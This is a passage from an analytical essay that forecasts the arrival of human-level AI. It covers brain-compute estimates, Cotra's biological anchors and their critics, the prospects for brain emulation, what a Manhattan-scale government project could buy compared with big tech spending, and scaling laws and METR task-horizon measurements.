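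Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than $10^{21}$. These figures estimate what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge, though a better engineer might use fewer.

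### A lifetime of arithmetic

Developers now get most of an AI system's software by training it, so it makes more sense to compare training a model with raising a person. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did so in a long draft report. A person takes roughly 30 years, or $10^9$ seconds, to reach full productivity. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated that the brain does

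$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

operations in that time.

AI developers have already passed this figure. Google's language model PaLM took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Outside estimates are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), equal to 20 human lifetimes of computation, and $4 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok 3 (2025), equal to 400. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so the size of the largest run of 2026 is uncertain, but it was probably larger than Grok 3's.

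None of these models could do everything a person can. So either $10^{15}$ operations per second is too low an estimate for the brain, or current training gets less ability out of each operation than a child's brain does. A human lifetime would involve more compute than Grok 3's training only if the brain did more than $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, 400 times that estimate. This is above Carlsmith's main range but below the highest estimates.

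Good evidence supports the second explanation. Cotra calculates that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. GPT-3 did only about $3 \times 10^{12}$ operations for each second's worth of reading, several hundred times fewer than the brain does in a second, but it needed far more reading. Babies may also have a head start, because evolution has given them a feel for faces, language and the way objects move.

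Training an AI with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime was therefore not enough to reach human level with the methods of 2022 to 2025. Better training methods could close the gap without more computation, so this doesn't show that human-level AI is far away.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra never expected $10^{24}$ operations to be enough. Cotra's draft report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses six "biological anchors", which are different ways of estimating from biology how much compute is needed to train such AI. Cotra associates a change of this size with economic growth rising from about 3% to 30% a year. AI could have that effect without being able to do every job, so transformative AI is not the same as HLMI.

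Most of the anchors use the formula

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $F$ is the number of operations the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would take in during one second. $H$ is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. $N$ is the number of such stretches of experience needed, which rises with the number of parameters.

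Cotra set $F$ at about $10^{16}$, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A neural network like those of 2020 that ran at this speed would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. Cotra was most uncertain about $H$. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might not get any for years.

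| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Thousands of times the arithmetic a brain does by age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
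| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the arithmetic in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The short-horizon figure corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{13}$ half-minute stretches. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ creatures were alive at any time over a period of $10^{16}$ seconds. Each was assumed to have a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which did $10^4$ operations per second.

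Cotra raised the lifetime anchor from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, partly because machines need much more data than people and partly because the things people build usually cost far more to make than their natural counterparts. Cotra then ruled out the lowest values, which raised the anchor to $10^{28}$. AlphaStar had used about $10^{23}$ operations and cost around $1 million, and if a little more computing could transform the economy, some company would probably have bought it already.

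Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts of computing. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

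Cotra has since moved to earlier dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a greater chance that training with quick feedback would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. In a 2023 discussion, *AI Timelines*, Cotra's median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036. In early 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that forecasts made that January for AI's software skills already seemed "much too conservative".

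### How one growth rate moved the date by decades

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, attributes the error in Cotra's original median mainly to the estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. That estimate relied on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, which would be a broader and less well-defined task. Alexander reports that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra assumed 1.3 times. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least research.

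Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since 2020. By Alexander's account, Cotra's assumptions had it growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If it grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time it takes to get from $C_0$ to $C_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_0)}{\ln g}$$

The medium-horizon anchor is $10^{11}$ times the training compute of GPT-3. Compute would grow that much in about 20 years at the slower rate or 11 at the faster one, reaching the anchor in 2040 or 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because growth in the model slows after 2025. Alexander also describes a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's extended version of the model and got 2030.

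At the faster rate, even needing a thousand times as much computing would add only three years, which is why Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered. But this is true only while rapid growth continues, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending forever. If growth slows before they have enough computing, a thousandfold error could add decades.

Nobody has tested the anchors themselves either. Grok 3's training run, adjusted for five years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, comes to roughly $10^{29}$ operations in Cotra's 2020 terms. That is a hundredth of the short-horizon median and about 1/300,000 of the medium-horizon one. Grok 3 was not transformative, which is consistent with Cotra's model but would also be consistent with many others. The newer growth rates also don't show that $3 \times 10^{34}$ operations will be enough for transformative AI.

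Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because METR finds that AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and has moved on to tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse two measures. METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Models trained largely by next-token prediction, with almost no wait, now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, though reinforcement learning on longer tasks has also contributed to their abilities.

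### Would a different design need the same budget?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that the amount of computing the brain uses depends on its design, and AI developers are building something different. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Developers who don't understand intelligence may need vastly more computing than the brain uses, and a better idea might let them manage with far less. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050.

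Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the draft report explicitly doesn't make. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* presents the method as a way to set limits on the date. If training an enormous network would work, human-level AI should arrive by about the time someone can afford to train one, or earlier if researchers find a cheaper way.

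This defends an upper limit reasonably well but a median less well, because an upper limit should be later than the best guess. Cotra recognised the problem and thought the model underestimated the chance of success at later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. The limit also depends on Cotra's judgement that there is a 90% chance that one of the anchors, or something requiring less computation, would be enough. The brain shows that human-level thinking is physically possible with the brain's own design, but not that training a neural network will produce it, however much computation is used.

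The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that such an elaborate model depended on just one or two numbers. Nostalgebraist's main example was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and a secondary example was the weak evidence on algorithms. Alexander thinks the secondary example proved to be the important one. He also finds that progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected, because no new method has replaced deep learning, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the judgment about timing is still a forecast.

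### Copying the brain itself

Brain emulation mostly avoids Yudkowsky's objection, because engineers would copy the brain's design as well as match its computing power. They would scan a brain, trace its wiring, work out how each cell behaves and run the resulting model on a computer.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match a brain's outward behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. A faithful emulation would reproduce the processes inside the writer's brain, including those that store the memory.

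In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated when a $1 million computer would be fast enough to emulate a human brain. The answer depended on how much detail the model needed. A model with simple spiking neurons would need $10^{18}$ operations per second, which they expected by 2019. Modelling the detailed electrical behaviour within each cell would need $10^{22}$, which they expected by 2033. If the behaviour of single molecules mattered, the date was 2111. Sarma and colleagues attribute to them an overall estimate of about a 50% chance of human brain emulation by 2064.

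Scanning and tracing have improved a great deal since then. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome, and people correct the software's mistakes. The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, appeared in 1986 and cost around $16,500 per neuron. Connectomes of small animals now cost about $100 per neuron.

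In 2024 researchers completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with 140,000 neurons, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a working model from it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes how the Berkeley group fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of its connections and whether they excited or inhibited it. The results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced activity involved in feeding and grooming. It couldn't fly or learn, and the group had silenced most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering.

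In April 2025, after seven years of work, a large team published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle that took part, says the map covers half a billion synapses and includes recordings of the neurons' activity. People have checked only a small fraction of the mapped neurons.

Checking the tracing of each neuron was the main obstacle to mapping a whole mouse brain. Correcting one neuron can take 40 hours or more, so correcting all 70 million would take about 1.4 million person-years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking would cost $7–21 billion and the images $200–300 million. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a neural network that cuts the human work about 80-fold by rejecting connections that don't look like real neurons. Other researchers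 swell the tissue to 20 times its normal size so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and the non-profit laboratory E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins. Schons thinks these methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years, at a cost of $100 million to a few hundred million.

Running a large brain model is also mostly an engineering problem. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed because the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from each other. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. Computers can therefore simulate as many neurons as a brain has before anyone knows in detail how those neurons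 are connected.

### From wiring to behaviour

Turning a map of the brain's wiring into a running model still needs scientific research. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly, how each cell responds or how the connections change as the animal learns. The best way to find out is to record neurons in a living brain. The most complete recordings so far capture about 80% of the neurons at once in young zebrafish and about half in the worm. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, measured 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future.

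They propose to learn the relation between structure and behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then use it to infer from dead tissue how a mouse's or a person's neurons behave. Nobody knows whether this will work. It is also unclear which details matter, since hormones, other types of brain cell and hundreds of signalling chemicals might all be necessary.

Critics point out that researchers have had the worm's connectome for 40 years and still can't emulate the worm. Schons replies that the problem is missing data, because a crawling worm twists too much for microscopes to follow its neurons. The fruit fly model partly supports Schons, since wiring and simple neurons were enough to reproduce a few real circuits. But a model of feeding doesn't show that the same approach will work for memory or planning.

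*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists how much a model would improve with better data among the field's open questions. The Human Brain Project also lacked a measurement of how results depend on inputs. Schons's estimates for a working emulation therefore become much less certain as the brains get larger.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Cost of first emulation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
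| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | Up to about 140,000 | Whole fly brain | About $100 million | 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Schons calls these estimates optimistic and says the later ones depend on success with smaller brains. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, pushing it to between the late 2060s and the 2090s. The human budget also looks low. Schons's extrapolation from the mouse puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, so the cost per neuron would have to keep falling to meet that budget. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also predicts that human emulation is a few decades away.

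Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money could probably speed up the imaging and tracing. It would help less with finding out which details matter, though it could pay for many more experiments on flies and fish. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemical reactions take time.

The first human emulation would probably combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of a particular person. It would also be expensive to run. Schons estimates that even a human brain model made of the simplest simulated neurons would need about 20,000 chips. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It could therefore think as well as a person and still be far too expensive to count as HLMI.

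## What would a Manhattan-scale project buy now?

Copying a human brain might cost tens of billions of dollars, but few people propose that governments fund this route to human-level AI. Most proposals are for a larger version of what AI companies already do, which is to train neural networks on as many chips as they can get.

### Proposals for a state project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He doesn't think the government has to nationalise the companies, which might instead work for it as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

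Aschenbrenner meant this as a forecast of what officials will do once they are frightened enough. His precedent is the Covid pandemic, when within weeks Congress went from doing very little to spending more than 10% of GDP. The forecast therefore depends on officials becoming convinced that AGI is close. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

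That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a government project to build AGI the first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes it as calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that it gave no specific investment strategies.

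In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of nuclear comparisons; Gibbons, 2026). Nine months later President Trump started the Genesis Mission, which Wright's department runs. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), also compares the effort to the Manhattan Project but does not mention AGI. It directs the department to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform and use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and semiconductors. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

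The Genesis Mission's budget is also far from Manhattan scale. In July 2026 the White House science adviser announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The first 278 awards came from a $293 million call for proposals. The largest is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*). In October the department added $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

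By early December 2026 the United States still had no public project to build human-level AI. In September six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on safety controls and outside auditing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The president also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so a government "Super Intelligence" programme may have nothing to do with machines smarter than people. Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, so his prediction could still come true.

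### Epoch AI's calculation

In the Epoch AI article *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how large a training run a government project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assume that the government pools private companies' computing power and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

The Manhattan Project's share of GDP, 0.4%, would have been about $122 billion in 2025. For Apollo, Berg and Ho use 0.8%, or $244 billion, a figure that includes all of NASA's spending. Their calculation assumes the larger annual budget for three years.

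Berg and Ho then estimate how many chips this would buy. In 2025 a dollar spent on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, bought $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second, which implies a price of roughly $45,000 per chip. They set aside a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware and assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Three years of spending would then buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s.

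All these chips would work on one model for 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds. In practice chips manage only about 40% of their top speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data. But they run twice as fast if the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. The total number of operations is therefore

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

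Berg and Ho also made an estimate from Nvidia's sales. The United States already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware, and on the existing trend companies would buy about another $230 billion worth each year. That comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents, which Berg and Ho calculate could do $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations in 100 days. Assuming 40% of top speed and 8-bit numbers, as before, the total would be closer to $1.8 \times 10^{29}$. The difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough, and their headline figure is $2 \times 10^{29}$, which is 500 times the training compute of Grok 3 and about 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

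Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 500-fold growth takes about four and a half years, so without a state project a company would reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations in the second half of 2029. Berg and Ho conclude that the project would be about two years ahead of trend. A smaller budget of 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share, would buy half as much computing but shorten the lead by just six months.

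Most of the advantage comes from putting everyone's chips under one organisation, not from extra money. The $244 billion budget is close to the $230 billion a year that companies were expected to spend on hardware anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the chips would, by itself, give the largest project four to five times as much computing, which is worth about a year. The government could do this only once, and after that the project could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

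### Electricity, testing and Taiwan

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They assume all the chips are in one place, which is the hardest case. Power companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim most of it under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Berg and Ho estimate the power plants would cost about $8 billion, or 3% of one year's budget.

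The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. At full power, 27 million actual H100s and their cooling would draw about 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho expect newer chips to be more efficient, which roughly halves the figure. They then seem to multiply it by 40% because the chips do only 40% of their maximum arithmetic. But a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. Without that last step, the run would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity. Power would still cost only a small part of the budget, but the project would have to find many more turbines by 2027 or spread the training over several sites.

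Berg and Ho have doubts of their own, because developers don't normally jump straight to a model 500 times larger. They run experiments and smaller trial versions first, and each has to finish before they can learn from it. If a developer scaled up tenfold at a time and needed six months for each step, a 500-fold increase would take about a year and a half, however many chips were available. Berg and Ho suggest that this kind of work is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected.

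A government is also most likely to start a crash programme in a crisis, and the crisis might be a war over Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made. The project would then get very few new chips, even with strong political support. Even in peacetime, such a large buyer would push up chip prices, and the calculation doesn't include that increase.

### What the companies already spend

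Private spending has since exceeded all of Berg and Ho's budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the capital budgets for the year that the four largest spenders reported to investors in October 2026. Most of this money goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. The shares below use a GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure Berg and Ho's budgets imply. The economy has grown since 2025, so the true shares are slightly lower.

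| Company | Capital budget, 2026 | Share of US GDP | Compared with the Manhattan Project's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.7% | 1.8 times |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 0.6–0.7% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.6% | 1.4 times |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.4–0.5% | 1.1–1.2 times |
| Total | $720–740 billion | 2.4% | 6 times |

Each of the four is spending a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Together they spend the Manhattan Project's entire inflation-adjusted cost about every three weeks, and it takes them less than three days to spend as much as the government has committed to Genesis.

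Only part of these budgets goes towards building human-level AI. They also cover Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries, and much of the computing serves paying customers. In late 2025 Amazon's cloud business had $200 billion of orders waiting and Google's had $155 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). The companies don't publish how much of their computing goes on research and training. If that share were a sixth, they would be spending about the same share of GDP on better AI as the government spent on the bomb in its most expensive year.

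Levin and Maas's sprint project would have at least ten times the resources of existing projects. A budget of $122 billion would now add only 17% to what these four companies spend. Ten times their spending would be about a quarter of American GDP, so a state project could no longer increase the country's total effort tenfold. It could still be much larger than any one laboratory, since $122 billion is nearly twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026.

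Money also buys less computing than the totals suggest. Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips cost more, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*, so some of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more computing. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its budget by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A government with more money would face the same delays unless it could get suppliers to build faster or took capacity from someone else.

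### If the project started in 2027

Berg and Ho's project would have started in 2025. If the government instead spent the same share of GDP, 0.8% a year, from 2027 to 2029, it could buy cheaper chips and, by their formula, pay for a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations at the end of 2029. But if the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, a private company would reach about $3 \times 10^{29}$ by then. The government's budget alone would no longer put it ahead of the trend, so to get ahead it would also have to take over the companies' chips.

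This comparison assumes that companies can keep increasing their spending, and investors are less sure of that than they were. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies may spend up to $828 billion this year, and that the cost is reducing their cash flow. If investors stopped funding that growth, a government that kept spending could make a bigger difference than it would today, and might keep the old trend going for several years after private companies gave up.

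### Whether the spending shows that the goal is near

Three of Levin and Maas's six signs concern money and the people who control it. AI almost certainly now has one of them, capital intensity. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and buildings, which shows that money can buy more computing. Measurements of the models are needed to tell whether more computing brings enough ability.

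The evidence for parallel routes is weaker. Several companies are trying to build human-level AI, but nearly all of them use the same general method, whereas one of the Manhattan Project's ways of separating uranium could fail without the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's general method can reach human level, and that if it can, each company has an 80% chance of succeeding. One company then has a 40% chance overall. Three have

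$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.2^3) \approx 49.6\%$$

and no number of companies can get above 50%, because if the method doesn't work they all fail together.

AI companies are raising and spending far more than in 2020, when no AI laboratory had funding of several billion dollars a year. Basu writes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, the four large companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. These companies see their next models before anyone else and are risking their own money, so their spending is some evidence that they expect much better AI.

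It is weaker evidence that they expect human-level AI, because they might spend almost as much without it. A company with $200 billion of orders needs data centres even if its models never improve. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is near. You also think a company would spend this much with 90% probability if it is near, and with 60% probability if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

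$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} \approx 0.64$$

Odds of 0.64 to 1 are a probability of 39%, so the spending should raise your estimate from 30% to 39%. The four companies' decisions are not independent evidence, because the companies watch the same trends, hire from the same laboratories and fear being left behind by each other. If the decisions were independent, you would multiply the odds by 1.5 four times and get 68%, but the right answer is probably much closer to 39%.

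Companies have made this kind of mistake together before. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more optical fibre than they could use, partly because many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year. Many of those people invested heavily because of this belief, and much of the fibre lay unused for years. Traffic did become enormous, but much later than they had expected.

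How companies divide their chips between research and paying customers would be a better sign of what they expect. A company that expected human-level AI within two or three years would have good reason to turn customers away and use the chips for research. One that mainly expected to sell more of what it already had would use them to serve customers, but its total spending would look the same.

The government's behaviour doesn't suggest that officials think human-level AI is about to arrive. They signed a voluntary agreement with the companies and put a few billion dollars into AI for science. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This is only weak evidence, since by Aschenbrenner's account officials were also slow to see the importance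 of the bomb. In 1939 they gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and for months in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb could be built.

### What the state would add

Pooling chips is the clearest contribution a Manhattan-scale project could make, but Berg and Ho's calculation leaves out the business that AI companies would lose. If the project used nearly all the country's AI chips for 100 days, the companies would have almost none left to serve their customers, whose payments help buy the next chips. If the project took only half the chips, its lead would shrink by half a year at the usual rate of growth.

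Merging laboratories would also let researchers share methods they now keep secret, and would stop several teams from paying for the same failed experiment. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this would save. A merger could backfire, because a single management might drop an idea that a rival would have tried.

The government has powers over electricity that companies lack. It can put its own turbine orders first, take power from existing plants and change permit rules. It has already sped up federal permits for data centres, according to the official site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Aschenbrenner puts more weight on security, because he thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies. Better security might preserve an American lead, but it wouldn't bring human-level AI sooner, and strict secrecy could slow researchers down.

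A government can also pay for work that has no customers, such as a first emulation of a mouse brain, which Schons estimates would cost less than 1% of one year's Manhattan-scale budget. Spending on methods that don't depend on today's neural networks would add a separate route to human-level AI, which spending another hundred billion dollars on the same chips would not. It probably wouldn't make human-level AI much more likely in the next few years, but it would matter a lot if the current method stopped improving.

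This would take time to organise. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a state project is inevitable, expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". Pooling the country's chips would gain about a year, so the project would start with no lead if the companies and the government took a year to agree on terms and research slowed meanwhile.

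## What do measured trends in ability say about the date?

Larger budgets buy more computing, and researchers can estimate fairly well what more computing does in the first stage of training. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

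The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess adds a lot. As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The constant $E$, about 1.69 in the team's fit, is the loss that would remain however large the model was, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Both shrink slowly as $N$ and $D$ grow, because the exponents are only $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$ (with $A \approx 406$ and $B \approx 411$).

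By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text should have a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the right next token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

Predictions of this kind have worked. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

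### Why a falling loss doesn't schedule a skill

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is proofs, so a model could go from very poor to excellent at proofs while its loss hardly changed.

Small error rates also matter more on long tasks. If a job takes 100 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes less than 1% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability on the whole job, and the scaling law doesn't give the reliability of each step.

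Developers can predict some skills directly. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But in another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly. It did well.

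The formula also covers only next-token prediction, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. To find out what models can do, researchers have to test them on tasks.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR's task time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI ability in units that mean something outside AI. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as two hours long. METR then runs each model six times on every task, and a program checks the answers.

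To turn the results into a horizon, METR fits a curve for each model. In the form given by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and with the letters changed to avoid confusion with the scaling law, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people $t$ minutes. A more able model has a higher $a$, and $b$ sets how fast its chances fall each time the task gets twice as long. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is $t_{50} = 2^{a/b}$.

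A model with $a = 3$ and $b = 0.6$ has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 77% on an 8-minute task and 23% on one of just over two hours. Its 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

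A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to the next. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns the model after a failure will therefore often get the same failure.

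### From one hour to 27

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Progress sped up toward the end of that period. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

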